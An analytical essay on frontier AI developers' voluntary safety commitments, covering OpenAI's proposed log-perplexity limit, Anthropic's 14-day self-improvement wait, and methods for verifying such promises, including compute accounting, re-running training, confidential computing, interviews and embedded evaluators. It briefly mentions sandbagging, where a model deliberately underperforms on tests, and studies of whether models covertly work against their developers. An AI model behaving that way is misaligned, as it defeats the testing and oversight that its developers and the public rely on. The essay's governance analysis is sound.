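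In September, OpenAI said its red-teaming had uncovered a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool used in common web software. Brotli's developers have since released new versions and published a record of the flaw. This indirectly supports OpenAI's claim that it did the extra red-teaming, but it doesn't show that OpenAI paused training, since a company can do both at once.

OpenAI probably stopped most of the work it said it had stopped. Many of its employees would have known if it hadn't, and a false claim about how it manages catastrophic risk could violate California's SB 53. But OpenAI decided what the pause covered and when its own conditions were met, and it didn't announce the restart until 22 days after it happened. A rival that had agreed to stop for as long as OpenAI did would have kept waiting during that time.

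### What log-perplexity measures

On 22 November OpenAI published an essay in which Pachocki proposed a limit based on log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Before each token, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If p₁, p₂, … are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next in a test text of N tokens, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

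Suppose a model gives the three tokens in a text probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are about 0.11, 0.69 and 2.30, and the model's score is their average, 1.03. A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. The third token accounts for most of the score, so a model is penalised heavily for giving a low probability to the actual next token.

Pretraining lowers this score directly. Pachocki thinks pretraining creates a model's underlying abilities, and later methods such as RL mostly draw them out. For years, OpenAI has used the score to track its progress, and Pachocki published some of the results. Each percentage in the next table is the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the correct tokens, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

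| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which could make good use of a chain of thought |
| About 0.76 | 47% | A model that began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further abilities that nobody can yet specify |

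Pachocki thinks that AI could soon, perhaps as early as 2027, find better pretraining methods as suddenly as it began to solve mathematical problems. He doubts that monitoring and alignment would keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in the 0.68 to 0.70 range. He also proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone.

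### The number as a promise

A limit on log-perplexity has a clear advantage over most promises made so far because a developer can measure it repeatedly during pretraining and stop before reaching the limit, whereas tests for dangerous abilities often come only after training. A number also leaves less room for argument than a word like "meaningfully".

Developers can still disagree about how to measure the score. OpenAI calculated its figures on its own private code, so outsiders can't reproduce them. If OpenAI published the code, other developers' models could learn it during training and score better without becoming generally more capable. An independent body could hold a secret test text instead, but Pachocki doesn't name anyone to do this or to check compliance.

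The choice of text also affects who reaches the limit first. Pachocki concedes that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. It could also be a poor guide when comparing current models from different companies. A company that trained on little code, or on code very unlike OpenAI's, could build an equally capable model but get a worse score, leaving it more room under the limit. According to thezvi, OpenAI also acknowledges that it has little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that OpenAI's measurement method produced the shape of its graph.

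Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character file equally well, and the negative logarithms sum to 200 for both. If one splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the first scores 0.80 and the second 1.00. A company could get under the limit by changing only how its model splits text. Dividing by the number of bytes instead of tokens solves this, since both models then score about 0.29 bits per byte.

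A more serious problem is that log-perplexity misses gains from reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledges. On OpenAI's graph, thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between those releases, mostly through reasoning and other training after pretraining. A perplexity limit just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. A developer that reached a limit in 2027 could keep improving its model with RL without breaking its promise. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover such gains, but he doesn't say what they are.

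It is also unclear where to set the limit. Pachocki gives a range of scores in which he expects new abilities but doesn't propose a specific limit within it, and he admits that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. The lowest possible score on this text is also unknown. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining avoidable error if the lowest possible score is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30. Near the lowest possible score, small differences correspond to large gains in ability, so an error of 0.02 in the limit could matter a lot.

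The proposal is least exact about the condition for lifting the limit. Pachocki gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of a milestone, but he doesn't say how reliable it would have to be or who would judge it. OpenAI ended its September pause and announced afterwards that it had met its own condition. The limit could end the same way if each developer could decide for itself that it had reached the milestone.

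### How others responded

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI replied, in a statement quoted by thezvi, that Microsoft's own MAI-2 Base model had a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to that of the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and had OpenAI's permission to use the text. Suleyman called this access "a special case" and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte on a different text.

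Two companies can therefore compare their models this way if one lets the other use its test. However, Microsoft measured its own model, and nobody outside the two companies has confirmed the result. Microsoft also did not commit to stopping at any score. Its model, at 0.819, is much farther from the 0.68 to 0.70 range than OpenAI's, so a common limit in that range would restrict OpenAI first and give Microsoft time to catch up.

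Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the figures and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around". A colleague, writing in a personal capacity, preferred a perplexity limit to one on computing power alone, because developers are also learning to get more out of the same amount. Sam Altman said he hoped the field could agree on common limits and linked the idea to the White House Accord.

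Anthropic had not published comparable figures by early December. Nathan Calvin of Encode suspects that they appear in the unpublished parts of METR's report on the company, though he has no inside information. He argues that the numbers can't be very commercially sensitive, because OpenAI published its own. This doesn't follow, since Pachocki wrote that publishing would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, and OpenAI may simply have accepted that disadvantage. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to wait. It had just sold shares to the public, and thezvi notes that the quiet period restricts what it can say until 14 December.

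OpenAI gave better evidence of its intentions by publishing something useful to rivals than it could have by making a statement that gave up nothing. This shows that OpenAI is willing to share information, but not that it would stop at a limit when a competitor was close behind.

### A waiting period for new models

Amodei proposes to limit how quickly one generation of AI can help build the next. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in September, and *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he was already considering a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) made the proposal more definite by listing it as one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments,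 testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier in general. Amodei still considers it "both infeasible and undesirable" to stop or pause AI development altogether.

One proposal would legally require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not apply that model to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI ..." (quoted in Häggström, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), safety work is exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the legal waiting period.

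The effect depends on how quickly models follow one another. If a model takes c days to help build its successor, and the successor must then wait w days before starting on the next model, a developer can complete at most 365/(c + w) generations a year. The next table gives this maximum for some illustrative values of c.

| Time to build the next model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
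| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 14 days | 26 | 13 | 4.9 | 3.5 |

When development is slow, a 14-day wait makes almost no difference. If AI shortened a generation to two weeks, the same wait would halve the number of generations but still allow 13 a year. A 60-day wait would allow at most about six a year, however fast development became. Amodei's proposal is meant to set this kind of limit, and he compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The table overstates the effect somewhat, because an older model can continue the research while the new one waits.

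Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that after self-improvement takes off, six more generations would be enough to reach an extremely dangerous level of capability. The waiting periods would then add 84 days in total, compared with about 12 to 18 months under the proposed law. Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step" and says Anthropic may lengthen the wait. Amodei's case for the proposed law is stronger than his case for the experiment. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so two weeks without the newest model's help gives people little extra time to study that model.

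Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to the legal version for a different reason. He argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never discusses aligning the officials who would control its speed, and that large companies would write the rules to keep out competitors. This is a reason to restrict the agency's discretion, for example by fixing the length of the wait in law, but it is a weak argument against Anthropic waiting voluntarily.

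### Where the waiting period is vague

Fourteen days is as exact as any perplexity score, but Anthropic could interpret the rest of the sentence in several ways.

Developers train models in stages and can use early versions before training ends. If the 14-day wait starts at the end of pretraining, it could be over before the finished model exists. If it starts after all the training, the wording still allows Anthropic to use a nearly finished version for research in the meantime. A stricter rule would bar the use of any version of the new model until the wait was over.

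It is also unclear which models would trigger the wait. Advancing the frontier could mean beating Anthropic's own earlier models or beating everyone's, either in one skill or overall. If only a world-leading model counts, Anthropic could avoid the wait whenever a competitor was ahead.

The phrase "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" is the hardest to check because it depends on the work's purpose. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. A program that makes training faster could be used for both a safety experiment and the next frontier model. Even if Anthropic recorded every use of the new model, a reviewer would still have to judge the purpose of each use, and many uses would have more than one.

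Anthropic could avoid most of these arguments by blocking the new model from all internal work except a published list of safety projects. A reviewer would then need to check only who had used the model and for which project. Anthropic's staff would also lose the use of the new model for ordinary programming, but for 14 days that loss seems modest.

### A limit on level and a limit on speed

Pachocki's proposal would stop developers at a certain level until monitoring improves, while Amodei's would limit how fast they advance but not how far. A developer could comply fully with either proposal and still violate the other.

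Once developers had agreed on a text and a way of measuring, the perplexity limit would be easier to check than the waiting period. An inspector could run a single test on each base model, but would also have to make sure the developer had not secretly trained another. Checking the waiting period would require continuous access to the company's records, because even a brief use of the model on the third day would break the promise. Outsiders could not check either limit from public information, because developers rarely release the base models behind their best products and nobody outside a company can see what it uses a new model for internally.

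For now, only the waiting period is a commitment. Anthropic can be criticised for breaking it, though calling it an "experiment" leaves the company free to stop. OpenAI and Microsoft have published scores but have not promised to stay above any of them.

A common test would also make the waiting period more exact. Developers could agree that a model advances the frontier if its log-perplexity is at least, for example, 0.01 lower than that of any earlier model, and that the wait begins as soon as any version of the model meets that threshold. A developer could then no longer choose which of its models triggered the wait. But the agreement would need a second trigger for gains from reasoning, or the developer of a model like GPT-5.2 could begin work on its successor immediately.

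## What outsiders can check, and by what methods

OpenAI and Microsoft measured their own models' log-perplexity, and only Anthropic can tell whether it is waiting 14 days. Outsiders with enough access could check both the measurements and the wait. Some methods need no access because they use only what a company publishes. Others require the developer to let outsiders inspect its data centres or code, or question its staff.

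### Scoring what companies publish

In July 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from seven AI companies, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting the weights of unreleased models. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024.

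The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The promise to protect weights, for example, became three: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for them, whether it runs a programme to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to staff who need it. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, 480 scores in all, and gave a source and a quotation for each. The two agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, not leaks or press reports, showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

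The average company score was 52% in the published abstract of Wang and colleagues' paper and 53% in another version. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for securing model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (A table in the paper gives 23%, apparently because the software company Palantir gets all three points there instead of none.) The highest average, 92%, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many companies got those points automatically because they don't make models that generate either.

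The 17% score reflects what companies publish about protecting their weights, not how well they protect them. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that does everything it promised but keeps quiet about it scores zero, the same as a company that does nothing, because a reader of their websites can't tell them apart. Giving silent companies the benefit of the doubt would be worse, since companies could then raise their scores by publishing less. But a conscientious company has the best reason to keep quiet about security, because a detailed description of its defences could help a thief.

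For promises of restraint, the opposite error, giving credit for a broken promise, matters more. A company can publish an excellent policy, break it in private and keep its points. Someone scoring public documents would have missed OpenAI's accidental grading until the company disclosed it. Wang and colleagues gave credit even when a company's public conduct was mixed. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

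Almost all of the 30 indicators describe things a company should do, and actions are far easier to document than restraint. Scoring companies on these indicators is inexpensive and can be done now, but it mainly shows which promises a company has never reported on. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show they were kept, and that companies report on each one, for example after six months.

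### Testing the released model

Anyone who can use a model can test what it does. The British AI Security Institute and others already do this routinely. Testing works fairly well for checking promises about behaviour, such as a promise that a model will refuse to help make a weapon. It works badly for promises about how a developer built or trained a model, because different methods can produce the same behaviour.

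Testing a model's answers cannot show whether it uses recurrence, the looping of layers that OpenAI reportedly used in Astra. A looped model would give the same answer to every question as a model that stores identical copies of the looped layers.

Testing a model may also fail to reveal whether a grader mistakenly saw its reasoning during training. If the grader gives the same scores it would have given without seeing the reasoning, training produces the same model. If the scores change, the model may behave differently, but a tester has no copy trained without the mistake to compare it with.

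A model's abilities are also poor evidence of how much computation went into training it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that would have taken 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train two years ago might take 10²⁵ now. A surprisingly capable model could therefore come from a huge training run or from better methods.

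Testers also see only the models they are given. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, lists sandbagging among the open problems in evaluating models. Sandbagging is when a model deliberately does badly on a test.

### Accounting for computing power

A large training run occupies thousands of specialised chips for months, and outsiders can track chips and electricity much more easily than ideas. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into two tasks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been peer reviewed. Inspectors have to check that declarations about the use of computing power are accurate and that the declared uses are permitted. They also have to check that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. A developer that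 wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught, so strict checks on declared uses achieve little if checks for undeclared uses are weak, and vice versa.

Compute accounting deals with undeclared uses of known data centres. It has three steps:

1. Inspectors establish how many chips a data centre has, ideally by tracking chips from the factory onwards.
2. The operator keeps a register of every job, including which chips ran it and for how long.
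3. Sensors outside the chips record electricity use and other physical signs, and inspectors compare the readings with what the declared jobs should have needed.

If the operator runs a secret job on the same chips, the declared jobs will seem too slow, the chips will use too much power, or the pattern of power use will look wrong.

Inspectors can limit how large a secret run could have been without explaining every hour of every chip, because the run could only have used the unexplained chip time. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips could perform 10²² operations in 7.3 days under realistic but optimistic assumptions, or about 10¹⁵ operations per chip per second. A data centre with 10,000 of these chips has a million chip-days available over 100 days. If inspectors can account for 95% of them, the remaining 50,000 are enough for about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. This rules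 out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, but not one of 10²⁴.

| Chips in use for 100 days | Share to account for to rule out a run of 10²⁴ | Share to account for to rule out a run of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 98.8% | Any 10,000 chips would need about 116 days |
| 100,000 | 99.9% | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 98.8% |

The more chips a company owns, the more exact the accounting has to be to enforce the same limit.

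Inspectors would have less to check if the chips were physically unable to train a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes putting chips in small groups with slow connections between the groups. During training, chips constantly have to exchange the updates they calculate, which would be impractical over the slow connections, but each group could still run a finished model. The restriction would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication.

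Compute accounting doesn't show what a job was for, and an operator could exaggerate how much computation a declared job needs and use the difference for something else. To prevent this, inspectors need a good estimate of how efficiently the job could run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. The method also misses data centres that inspectors don't know about. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

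Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that rules about computation in data centres could not yet be verified, but could be after five years of serious effort. They thought monitoring devices outside the chips might take only several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, though full-scale verification would need at least a year of preparation. No frontier developer appears to have installed a complete system of this kind. For now, outsiders can use satellite images, chip sales and power supplies to estimate which companies could do a very large run, but not whether they did.

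### Re-running parts of the training

Even perfect accounting shows only that a job used as much computation as the operator declared. Inspectors can repeat parts of the job to check that it was the one declared.

1. During training, the developer saves the state of the model at regular intervals, along with the code and data it used.
2. It gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment, a short string calculated from the saved files. The string doesn't reveal what is in the files, but if the developer later alters them, they will no longer match it.
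3. The inspectors then choose some intervals at random.
4. On computers that both sides trust, they load the state from the start of each chosen interval, repeat the training and compare the result with the state the developer saved at the end.

The developer must commit to its files before the inspectors choose which intervals to check, or it could prepare honest files for only those intervals. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking training that someone else carries out, follows this sequence. The task fixes the order of the training data in advance, so checkers can reconstruct any interval. The task in *OVIG* is public, but a frontier developer would want to keep its data and methods secret from the checkers, so the protocol is some way from being usable on a frontier model.

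Re-running a sample takes fairly little computation. If a run has 10,000 equal intervals, repeating 100 of them takes about 1% of the original computation. If the developer falsified 100 of the 10,000, inspectors choosing at random have a 63% chance of picking at least one falsified interval. Repeating 300 raises that chance to about 95%.

Inspectors may not recognise a falsified interval even if they choose it for checking. The same training can give slightly different results on different hardware, so inspectors have to accept small discrepancies, and a developer might be able to hide something within that margin. Baker and colleagues also warn that a developer could fabricate results it never computed, with code and data designed to pass the check. Researchers have proposed further tests to catch such fabrication, but Baker and colleagues still consider it an open challenge.

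Even if re-running works perfectly, two more gaps remain. Inspectors can only repeat training that the developer has declared, so they still need compute accounting to find undeclared training. A developer may also honestly declare training that its promise forbids. Re-running would confirm only that the declaration was accurate, so someone would still have to read it and notice the breach.

### Proving which code ran without revealing it

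Developers are reluctant to show inspectors their code and data, and confidential computing could partly solve this. Both sides send encrypted data to a chip, which makes the data available only to a program that both have examined. The chip runs the program and releases only the agreed result, such as "pass" or "fail", with a digital signature that proves which program produced it. The British AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety evaluations.

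Chips could also sign certificates during training to prove that particular code and data produced a particular model. Harack and colleagues describe two ways to check a developer's work using such proofs. One relies on security features already in some leading AI chips. The other uses new network devices that make cryptographic commitments about everything the machines send each other.

In both cases, the developer later takes its encrypted files to a neutral data centre that both sides helped to build and secure. A program there confirms that the files match the earlier commitments, tests them against the rules and reports only the result. Harack and colleagues suggest using both systems in parallel, so that a developer would have to defeat two different kinds of hardware.

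The first way is only as reliable as the chips. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student used a laptop to break an Intel security component that had a high security certification. In 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws in chips they have already sold, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. The second way doesn't rely on the AI chips, but nobody yet knows how much it would cost or how long it would take to install at scale.

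These estimates assume that a determined state is trying to defeat the system. A company that secretly attacked its own chips would have to involve some of its engineers, any of whom could report it. Existing features may therefore be good enough to check a company's promise some years before they are for a treaty between rivals.

Even tamper-proof chips would only prove which code ran. Inspectors would still need a program that recognises forbidden code, including code the developer has disguised. They would also have to make sure the developer was not doing the forbidden work on other chips that don't sign anything.

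### Interviews, records and intelligence

Some promises concern what people work on, which sensors in data centres can't check. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, has unusually detailed provisions for checking this. Under the agreement, a coalition led by the United States and China would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and approve and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

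The agreement also restricts research, because better methods would undermine limits on computation. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold each year, then after a little over four years a developer could match today's 10²⁴-operation model with only 10²² operations, too few for the coalition to monitor. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict four kinds of research:

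- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- methods for spreading training across many places, or otherwise evading the limits;
- better ways to manufacture AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. An international body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under supervision.

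To check compliance, the United States and China would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and monitor where they worked. They would place auditors in selected high-risk organisations, similar to the embedded evaluators that some developers have begun to allow. Governments would also gather intelligence and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research.

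If there was credible evidence of a violation at a particular site, inspectors could demand access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China. As drafted, this seems to let either country block an inspection on its own territory, much as the Soviet Union could have used its Security Council veto after Sverdlovsk.

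Interviews need no new technology, and a developer could let outsiders start them immediately, but it is less certain how well they work. Baker and colleagues note that interviewers may notice inconsistencies between accounts, but that success depends on how well the people involved can lie. Records help because an interviewer can ask about a particular file or meeting and compare the answers. But MIRI's full system requires powers that only governments have, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

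### Four forbidden activities compared

How easily outsiders can check a promise depends mostly on what breaking it requires. The next table compares four activities that developers have promised, or might promise, to avoid.

| Forbidden activity | What it requires | Best method | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training run above a size limit | Many chips, a lot of power, weeks or months | Compute accounting | A run in a hidden data centre, or one just above a low limit |
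| Recurrence in a model's design | A few lines of code | Inspecting the code, with proof that it produced the model | A change made after the inspection |
| Grading a model's reasoning | One faulty or deliberate setting among many training tasks | Checking what graders received | A rare error, or an indirect route into the score |
| Research on a banned idea | A few people, perhaps without special equipment | Interviews and intelligence | A small group that keeps quiet |

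**A training run above a size limit** is the easiest to check. At the rate used above, a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for almost four months. Inspectors could find signs of it before it finished, without reading any of the developer's code. To hide the run, a developer would have to conceal the chips, the electricity use and probably hundreds of people.

This advantage depends on the limit being high. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a thousand H100s could reach it in about 12 days, and 16 could reach it in two years. Inspectors would then need either extremely exact accounting or control over small groups of chips, which is why MIRI's draft includes both.

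**Recurrence** leaves no distinctive sign outside the company. Outsiders would learn very little from electricity readings, because looping layers takes about as much computation as adding them. But an inspector who can read the code needs to find only one loop. With confidential computing, a program could examine the code and report only whether it contains a loop, or the greatest depth it allows, which would keep the design secret. If OpenAI had used such a program for Astra and GPT-4, it could have proved Jakub Pachocki's "factor of two" claim without revealing either model's design.

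The inspector would also need proof that this code produced the released model. Re-running parts of the training would help provide it. The inspector would then need to confirm that OpenAI had not raised the number of loops afterwards, and could do so in part by repeating some of the model's answers on trusted computers with the declared settings.

**Grading a model's reasoning** is harder to check because a breach can occur in any training task, and a developer may have thousands. Repeating the training does little to help. If inspectors had repeated a sample of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training with the original code, they would have reproduced OpenAI's mistake and confirmed that the records were accurate. RL is also hard to repeat exactly, because the model writes its attempts partly at random and may use tools that give different results each time.

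Inspectors would do better to check the graders' inputs directly. A developer could make cryptographic commitments to those inputs during training. Later, a program in a neutral data centre could compare the inputs with the model's reasoning and report how many contained any of it. This would reveal the kind of error that OpenAI and Anthropic made, without showing inspectors the training tasks. It wouldn't catch a developer that penalised reasoning in another way, such as by filtering data, unless the program checked for that too.

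**Research on a banned idea** is the hardest to check. Scher and colleagues concede that an alternative approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers. The first stage of the research may happen entirely in someone's head. Harack and colleagues point out that a state can give a convincing account of what a known team is doing but can hardly prove that no other team exists.

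Outsiders are much more likely to learn of a secret project when many people work on it. Suppose each participant has an independent 2% chance of exposing the project in a given year. The chance that at least one of them exposes it that year is about 98% with 200 participants and about 6% with three. A large training run takes something like 200 people, but three are enough to develop a new idea.

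Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential to frontier work. Governments could interview that many people. But tens of millions of people may have basic technical knowledge of AI, and one of them could have the next important idea.

Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to check that nobody is training a new AI model than that an existing one is not doing forbidden research. In August 2025 they thought existing models probably couldn't contribute much to such research, but that looks doubtful now that METR has found Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

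The wording of a research ban can also make it hard to check. Inspectors can measure whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ operations, but they would have to judge whether a project would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence. A researcher could sincerely believe that the ban permitted a method for making medical models cheaper, even though the method would also make general-purpose models cheaper. A developer that wants others to trust its restraint should therefore promise not to use a method in large training runs, where inspectors can look for it, rather than promise not to research it.

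### Secrecy and false alarms

Developers and governments may refuse even an effective method if it exposes too much. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, partly because inspectors would have learned the biotechnology industry's trade secrets, according to Harack and colleagues. AI developers have similar concerns about their designs and data.

Apparently harmless measurements can also reveal secrets. Harack and colleagues cite research in which someone could extract data from an AI chip by measuring its power use 1,000 times a second, even though the chip was using confidential computing. Readings averaged over longer periods don't carry the same danger and still help estimate total computation. An agreement should therefore specify both what sensors measure and how often.

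A research ban would have a different drawback, because inspectors would be watching people. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse the power to track researchers, though they think an uncontrolled race towards superintelligence carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. Even if they are right, a government could use the system against researchers it disliked for other reasons.

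False alarms would be common even with accurate methods, because most data centres would be complying. Suppose inspectors monitor 200 data centres, and each compliant one has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm each month. That makes about 24 false alarms a year. If one data centre commits a real violation that year and inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting it, only about one alarm in 28 will be genuine. If most of the alarms came from one country, investigating them all could use up MIRI's yearly limit of 20 inspections.

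Inspectors could instead wait until two unrelated methods raise an alarm about the same data centre in the same month. If both methods have the error rates above and their errors are independent, a false alarm will occur only about once every four years. The chance of detecting the real violation falls from 90% to 81%, but about three quarters of the alarms will be genuine. The improvement is smaller if something innocent, such as a broken cooling system, can affect both methods.

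Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous evidence in stages. Inspectors would first ask for an explanation, then investigate, then check the site more intrusively, and only later demand a temporary pause or impose a partial penalty. A developer with nothing to hide could usually end the process early by answering the first questions.

Confidentiality makes violations harder to confirm. If a program checks a developer's confidential files and reports only "fail", inspectors can't tell whether the developer broke its promise or the program has an error. To show that it kept its promise, the developer may have to reveal some of the information the program was protecting. The parties should agree in advance who may examine the files after a "fail" result and what that person may tell the others. Otherwise, a developer that broke its promise could cite trade secrets and refuse access,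 just as an innocent one might.

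## Evaluators inside the company, auditors, whistleblowers and the law

Most ways of checking a promise require someone who can see the developer's records and is free to report what is in them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators do this from inside their companies. These promises were also informal, but they are easier to check than most because the evaluators can say publicly what the company let them see.

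### What the companies promised

On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as writing that embedded evaluators can check a company's claims "at the level of nuts and bolts". Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI that day, according to thezvi.

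"Employee-like" is vague, because employees of the same company differ a great deal in what they can see. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter that was much more exact. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks for at least the following:

- Evaluators have full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
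- Each company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are time-limited and protect only critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
- Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators can count on continued funding if they reach them.
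- Evaluators get the access of "highly privileged employees", including candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff. The only exceptions protect data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic's first embedded partner was the consulting firm Accenture. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* points out that Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to get businesses to adopt its AI tools, and that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest. This arrangement seems to fail the letter's first condition.

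The arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much closer to what Amodei had promised. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

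Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks. METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, including those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share details when the stakes justify it.

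This exception determines which promises METR can check. If Anthropic promised not to use recurrent depth, the team would need special permission to check whether it had kept that promise. The team could probably check without special permission what graders receive, or who used a new model during the 14-day wait.

Anthropic gives other evaluators less favourable terms than it gives METR. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses biological risks, is in that tier. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, so METR's terms may be partly the result of hard bargaining.

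The six-person team probably can't audit the whole company, but it can check a handful of exactly worded promises, and it will get further if the company has written them down. A common objection is that the team is too small. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and he expects the team to spend most of its time just keeping up with the documents. But some checks are quick. Redwood Research thought the one for exposed reasoning would take a couple of person-weeks to set up.

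### What OpenAI agreed to

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run to date, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment, of its monitoring.
- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests after training are good enough. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that in 2027 it also plans to study how the company uses the results when it decides on a release.
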